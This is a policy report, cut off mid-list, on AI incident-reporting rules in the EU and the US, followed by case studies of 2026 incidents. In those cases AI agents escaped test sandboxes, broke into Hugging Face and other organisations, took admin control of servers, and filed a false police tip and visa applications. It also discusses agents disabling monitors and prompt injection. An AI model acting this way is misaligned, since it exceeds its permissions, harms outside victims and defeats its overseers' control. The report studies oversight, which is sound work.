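The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delayed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

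Strictly speaking, the Omnibus did not delay the reporting duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates concern Chapter III, which sets out which systems are high-risk and the safety requirements they must meet. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, the duty almost certainly covers no systems yet. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the Chapter III rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

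This exemption has no general end date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could launch a recruitment tool in 2026 and never have to report an incident if it made no significant changes after December 2027. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may cover fewer systems over time, but companies will have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

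### Reports on general-purpose models

The second duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those that are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires the developer to track and document serious incidents. The developer must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures.

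Article 55 does not set a deadline in days for reporting incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident, according to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026). Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that follow neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means (*Article 55*). Without the Code's deadlines, it would be harder to prove that one of these developers had reported late.

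In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, based on the Code (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a protection that US drug makers also have.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

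For chatbots and agents, this duty will often be the only one that applies. While preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent is high-risk only if it does a high-risk job. If an office agent erased a small firm's records, an authority would probably hear about it only if the harm was serious, the underlying model carried systemic risk, and the model's developer learned of the incident.

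It is less clear whether the Act covers incidents inside AI companies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

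### Monitoring data that stay with the provider

Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect far more data than they report. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to gather and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers, who must monitor the systems they use and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement agencies.

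The provider of a recruitment tool might record how many applicants the tool assessed, how often recruiters overruled it, and whether it rejected women more often than men. An authority could use these figures to calculate error rates and compare them between versions, but Article 72 does not require the provider to send them to anyone. The provider has to put its monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation, and the authority automatically receives only the reports of serious incidents. It could count the incidents from these reports but not calculate their rate, because it would not know how many applicants the tool had assessed.

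An authority may also struggle to compare the data it requests from different providers. The Commission had planned to prescribe a standard monitoring plan, but proposed dropping it to give companies more flexibility. The amended Act requires only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027. Without a common format like Sentinel's, an authority could be unable to add up figures from different providers, even if they are all accurate.

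Developers that follow the Code of Practice also write a Safety and Security Model Report. Christoph describes it as covering how they tested the model, how they assessed its risks and how they report incidents. The report could help the AI Office judge a company's safeguards, but it does not record how people use the model.

### The power to demand information

The AI Office can question a developer without waiting for an incident. *Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission demand that a provider of a general-purpose model hand over the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the information it wants and the deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to make a request.

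The Commission could probably use Article 91 to obtain usage data. Reach is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the number of users in the EU seems relevant to whether a developer has assessed its risks properly. But each request must serve a stated purpose, and the article does not require developers to supply data regularly.

If a developer's answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It must first consult the board that represents the member states. The European Commission can appoint independent experts, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses access.

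According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also asked them how they complied with copyright law.

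Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that replying was optional. Developers of general-purpose models must answer requests under Article 91. The AI Office can also send simple requests about the AI systems it oversees. Companies may ignore these, but the Office can fine them for giving a misleading answer.

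The requests about monitoring could show the AI Office whether a developer would notice an incident in the first place.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect the confidentiality of information they obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets. The law therefore expects developers to share some secrets with authorities, much as NHTSA receives Tesla's full crash reports.

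Outsiders may learn less in Europe than they do from NHTSA, because Article 73 does not require authorities to publish incident reports. Without publication, journalists could not check the reports against news stories, as Lambert did with Tesla's. The Commission wants incident reports to fit the OECD's international format, which would help regulators in different countries compare incidents but would not make the reports public.

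### Criticisms of the rules

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. Critics object that the warning comes only after serious harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

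The Act makes a small exception, because a widespread infringement can include conduct that is only likely to cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues' advice to start with a narrow definition is also relevant to agents, since a company's monitors could block thousands of unauthorised actions a day. The AI Office could keep the number of reports manageable by asking only about actions that got past at least one safeguard, or that could have caused serious harm if nothing had stopped them.

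Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) also criticise the draft guidance in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, arguing that it assumes one system and one event when several AI systems can cause harm together. They point to the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and pushed up prices without explicit agreement. They also cite a cyberattack in which the attacker split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude.

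Better guidance on Article 73 would probably not have covered either case. Fuel pricing does not appear to be a high-risk purpose, and the draft guidance does not deal with general-purpose models such as Claude. The criticism is stronger where two high-risk systems control parts of the same power grid, since each provider could blame the other. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes, and Article 72 requires providers to study interactions with other AI systems, but each provider may lack the other's records. If the logs showed which systems had communicated, an authority could join the two sets of records, much as ASIAS joins the records of one flight. GovAI similarly recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent.

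Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complained in January 2026 that the draft guidance gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report incidents. The AI Office has since gone some way towards answering this. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels:

- Anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office oversees, but must give their name, and cannot use this channel for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.
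- People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
- Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain if they suspect that the developer has broken the rules.

An academic who discovers a dangerous fault in a general-purpose model does not clearly fit any of these. The channels are also meant for suspected violations of the law, so engineers with no complaint to make would probably submit few near-miss reports through them.

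The remaining criticism is that the provider of a high-risk system investigates its own product after an incident, as well as assessing the risk and correcting the fault. The EU has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, and GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The AI Office may appoint independent experts under Article 92, but their power is to evaluate the model. An incident may have more to do with a badly isolated test environment or a monitor that nobody was watching. To learn about those, the AI Office would have to request the company's records under Article 91 and rely on the company to have kept them. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Article 73 already bars providers of high-risk systems from making changes that could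 affect a later inquiry without first telling the authorities, but Article 55 has no such rule for general-purpose models.

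## US state laws and federal proposals for reporting AI incidents

California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. No federal law sets a similar rule for AI models in general, although NHTSA's order covers automated cars. Members of Congress have introduced two bills, and three federal agencies have invited voluntary reports. A White House task force has told companies that they must report, without naming a law that requires it.

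### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

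Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

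A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

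Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with them. Deception by the model is the only listed event that counts before anyone is harmed, and the developer is the first to judge whether it "materially" raised a catastrophic risk. This wording also left some doubt about whether the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was reportable.

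New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it close to California's law. It uses much the same thresholds and definition of an incident, so the main differences lie in how the reports work:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
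| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 requires a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report but would not be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so.

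A California report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The FDA requires much more from a drug maker. The California law does not require the model version, the logs or the number of sessions, so the state could not calculate a rate from these reports.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without identifying details. Because the law covers so few developers, readers may still be able to guess which company an incident concerns. New York's act should protect reports from public records requests in much the same way.

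California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which can include models not yet available to the public. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries, which are required whether or not anything has gone wrong, give the developer's own judgement of what could happen. After an incident, the state could use them to check whether the developer had foreseen the danger.

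SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against whistleblowing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. This protects some of the engineers whom a waiver of penalties could not help, but probably not an engineer who saw a near miss with no catastrophic potential.

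### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a much broader federal duty. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A developer of one of these models would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of the following had happened:

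- The model's behaviour showed that it was trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
- Someone stole the model's weights or made a credible attempt to, or the model tried to copy them out itself.
- The model showed that it could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones.
- Without prompting, the model showed that it could greatly speed up AI research, in a way that the developer believes could have serious implications for national security or public safety.
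- One of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or somebody else's actions prevented it.

The last item is a narrow near-miss rule. It would not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm, although the model's attempt might be reportable under the first item. The first item has no severity threshold, so a coding agent that tried to open a forbidden folder could trigger a federal report. Agents may do this very often, and Commerce could receive the flood of trivial reports that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. Commerce would have to write guidelines that prevent this, and the bill tells it to minimise undue burden.

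The bill excludes behaviour that came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model was not in production and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar in service. A company that orders a model to resist shutdown, to see whether it can, would probably not have to report the result. The exclusion would not apply if a model taking a mathematics test unexpectedly broke into another computer to find the answers, because nobody had designed the test to elicit a break-in.

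Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If a developer discovered such a risk on 1 March, it would have to report it by 8 March at the latest, and Commerce would have to notify Congress by 10 March. Commerce would also have to set a shorter deadline for developers in these cases, so Congress should hear sooner than that.

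In return, Moran's bill would exempt companies' reports from federal and state public records laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, much as the FAA may not use pilots' confidential reports to punish them. The developer would still be liable for the incident if someone proved the case from independent evidence.

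There are exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for preventing a risk to national security or public safety. The second exception could be very wide. If Commerce learned from a report that a model was dangerous, it could argue that restricting the model prevented a risk, while the developer could argue that the restriction amounted to regulation. A court might have to decide who was right.

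Under the bill, the Commerce Department could inspect records, issue subpoenas and fine a company up to $2 million a day for a continuing violation. It could use these powers only to enforce the reporting rules, so they would help it catch a company that hid an incident but would not let it halt a dangerous service. The bill does not require companies to report usage data, though Commerce could add this requirement.

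### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

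The bill borrows California's term but removes some of its conditions. Theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Deception in a test designed to elicit it would not count. Members of the public could also submit reports confidentially.

A report to the Commerce Department would have to include only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use, unless the department later required more. The bill does not give the department power to issue subpoenas or demand documents, so an official with a vague report would depend on the company's willingness to answer questions.

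If the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, however, he could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days while the company contested the order, and for 90 days after a final decision. This power would cover models used internally as well as public ones. The largest developers, probably about five companies, would also have to hire outside bodies to assess them continually. Those bodies would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours, but the under secretary would have no duty to pass incident reports on to him.

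A regulator that supervises AI systems continuously would need both the means to investigate late or missing reports, which Moran would give Commerce, and the means to halt a model, which Obernolte and Trahan would give it.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors list SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws it would override. California would probably gain more than it lost on incident reporting, since the federal definition is broader and the deadline shorter. But the bill does not itself protect whistleblowers. If courts struck down its transparency rules, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving companies with fewer duties than they have now.

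Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The 23 June text of Moran's bill had no bill number or committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers that month, which could put more pressure on the administration to oversee AI developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

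### Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Their document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed.

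According to the National Law Review (2026), the agencies define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these measures to set the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An agent that made an unauthorised payment or contacted outsiders without permission could cause such an incident without breaking into any computer. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

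An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something an agent reads, such as a web page. The distinction helps researchers study whether agents depart from their instructions on their own, but it is less useful for counting harm because the victim suffers the same loss either way.

The agencies ask companies to make any legally required reports first, then to share incidents and near misses voluntarily with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The agencies also ask companies to keep the evidence, including model weights, tamper-proof logs and records of the actions their controls rejected. A company that followed this advice could answer an investigator's questions months later and count its near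 misses from the rejected actions.

The agencies' document does not create legal duties, but lawyers who summarised it for the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which could matter in lawsuits and contracts. They also note that it does not address legal privilege. A company might therefore hesitate to volunteer an honest account of a near miss that a plaintiff could use against it.

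How much a regulator would learn depends heavily on these definitions. The table applies them to four invented events and shows whether each would call for a report:

| Event | SB 53 | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes | No, because a person did it |
| An agent at work disables the software that monitors it, and staff notice within an hour | Only if it used deception that materially raised a catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably | Yes |
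| Hidden text on a web page tricks an office agent into sending $20,000 to a criminal | No | Probably not | Probably not | No, because an attacker directed it |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, and he dies | Almost certainly not | Not unless Commerce adds it | Almost certainly not | No |

The answers under New York's law should match California's. All of these rules target large disasters or loss of control over a model, so they miss harms to one person at a time, including the conversations about suicide that Mengesha and colleagues tried to count.

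California covers some of these conversations in a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That figure will show how often a safeguard worked as intended, but not how often the chatbot failed to notice a user in danger or how many users there were.

### The task force's demand in October

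The Trump administration's own effort began with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal checks, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

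On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement did not specify what authority the group would have.

Six days later, the task force told AI companies to report agents that had gone out of control to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences (TRT Haber, *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the demand to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force called reporting a mandatory national security duty but did not explain how it would check compliance or what penalty it would impose (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*).

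A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by issuing a statement. That requires an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency makes under one. TRT Haber therefore overstates the demand when it presents it as the start of compulsory accountability under government supervision. Clayton was still considering mandatory reporting a week later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force's first meeting had produced plans for reporting protocols but no discussion of new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. By mid-November the administration had not announced any mandatory requirement.

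Companies still had reason to take the demand seriously. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, helps lead the task force. Another of its leaders, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing product-liability laws and said the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Product-liability law and the FTC's powers could be used to punish a company for harm its agent caused, or for lying about it, but they do not generally require the company to tell the government about an agent that escaped and did no damage.

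### Who would get relief from liability

In November the task force moved from discussing threats to discussing incentives, and press reports differed on who would benefit. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, said the 12 November meeting discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Separately, it discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose cyberattacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

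Bloomberg's account, relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, instead describes an effort to get AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for such incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer.

The relief was most likely meant for the victims of AI-driven attacks. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, reasoning that protections that were reasonable a short time ago might no longer keep an organisation safe. The official in Bloomberg's report similarly argued that the standards agencies use when they respond to cyber incidents may be out of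 date. That argument fits a hacked bank far better than a developer whose agent did the hacking.

An AI company that was attacked could presumably benefit too, which may explain Bloomberg's emphasis. None of the three accounts describes protection for a developer whose agent attacked somebody else. Moran's bill would go further by stopping governments and plaintiffs from using such a developer's report against it.

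It was also unclear how much protection the relief would provide. The task force was recommending that agencies hold back, which would not prevent a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Pilots can read the conditions for the FAA's waiver before they file a confidential report, but accounts of the 12 November meeting give no comparable conditions. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the government's statement about the meeting did not say which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary.

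Even so, victims' reports could help the government supervise AI developers. If a bank's logs showed an attack by an agent and the developer had reported nothing, the government would know to ask why. Reuters noted that AI firms had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

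The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives some legal protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. It shields them from liability for monitoring their own systems for threats and lets them exchange threat information without breaking competition law. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act also keeps shared information out of public records and limits what federal agencies may do with it.

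Congress has repeatedly extended the act for short periods. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. As of July 2026, its protections ran until 30 September, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A stopgap law that September extended them into early December, when they were due to expire unless Congress renewed them.

A lapse in the protections would weaken voluntary reporting at a bad time. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary programme in which companies and agencies use AI to find and fix security weaknesses. A company's lawyers might advise it to share less if they were unsure whether the protections would last another month.

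Even if Congress made the 2015 act permanent, it would only partly address AI incidents. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the technical traces of an attack and ways to block it. Much of the evidence from an agent's attack on another company's servers would probably qualify. Evidence of an unauthorised payment that an agent made through an account it was allowed to use might not, although the agencies' October practices would count the payment as a control incident.

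### The milestones of 3 December

On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the September accord and agreed dates for carrying it out. The Standard (2026) reports the White House's list:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same day, the companies will announce a process for internal controls that, among other things, ensure models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
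- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for these controls.
- By that date, they will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the accord.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, notes that the accord remains nonbinding. A company would therefore not break the law by missing a deadline. None of the four milestones requires a company to tell the government about an incident. An external auditor might find one, but would report it to the company that hired it unless their contract said otherwise.

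The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If the count starts from its announcement on 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027, one day after the last milestone.

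## What regulators learned of the 2026 AI agent incidents, and when

AI companies had already voluntarily disclosed many of that year's incidents when the White House told them in October 2026 that reporting was compulsory. From July to October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside organisation. These counts come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is above 80.

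### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete the test. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had got in.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their own network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

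OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the danger. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders took an internal software server offline after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI reported the flaw in the server software to its maker on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

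Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In its report, OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

### A false tip to the police and 20 visa applications

An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026. The police website's spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police said the model was part of a test on randomly selected websites. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

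Anthropic also discovered in late September that a test model had submitted visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 9 October. A State Department official said the department had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked its systems.

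Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The public learned their names from other sources. The police had issued a press release that morning, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, and the State Department official had spoken to reporters.

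Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, while OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic may have spent some of that time looking for similar cases, but it could have sent the police a short notice first and the details later.

### How long each disclosure took

The table also includes a second OpenAI case, in which agents gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. The numbers in brackets are days since the event, and a range means only the month is public.

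| Case | Event | Company discovered its role | Company told the victim | Public learned of its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | 9 October (83) |
| Anthropic, 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October (38–68) | 9 October (39–69) |
| Anthropic, earlier visa application | May | Late September | 8 October (130–160) | 9 October (131–161) |
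| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | (84) | Unclear |

The Medicare figure is the weakest, because it comes from the Mitiga executive's article, which gives no dates to support it.

The victim was a government body in every case except the Hugging Face breach, so notifying the victim also meant notifying an authority. But a police department or visa office does not supervise AI developers and can do little about the model. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, though the date is unclear.

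Evidence can be lost during long delays. The Mitiga executive, whose company sells security services, says organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. A victim with that limit would have had six days left to save its records when OpenAI told Australia, and the records of the visa application in May would already have been deleted.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than the average for all incidents, because the table can't include incidents that no one has found yet. The longer an incident stays hidden, the longer its delay.

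### Who found the incidents

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, and its announcement seems to have led to further discoveries. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack several weeks later. OpenAI's more detailed account puts the delay at nine days and describes the two companies comparing their records. Hugging Face had seen an attacker and OpenAI had seen its agents misbehaving, but they could tell these were the same event only by matching credentials.

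Anthropic then searched its records in response to OpenAI's announcement, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

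That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained a fourth breach, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic might never have found the breach if it had not agreed to share its records with METR.

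Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other breach as serious. It found the false police tip 19 days after publishing that result. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious than the breaches, but it shows that a company's search will mostly find the kind of incident it was looking for.

These searches also give a rare measure of exposure, because Anthropic reported how many transcripts it checked. Three breaches in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. The first rate is the better guide to the danger of these tests, because Anthropic had selected transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In many of the others, the model probably could not have. A regulator that asked for "the number of test runs"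 without defining the term could receive either 141,000 or 481 million.

Governments found few of the incidents themselves. In one exception, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

### Whether any law required a report

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach in California, although the state's law, SB 53, was already in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or very large losses. The breach caused none of these. That leaves deception by the model, which has to meet three conditions:

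- **The model deceived its developer to get around its controls.** The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they deceived anyone is harder to establish. They may simply have used every means available.
- **The developer did not design the test to elicit the deception.** The breach probably meets this condition. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but did not intend an attack on a real company.
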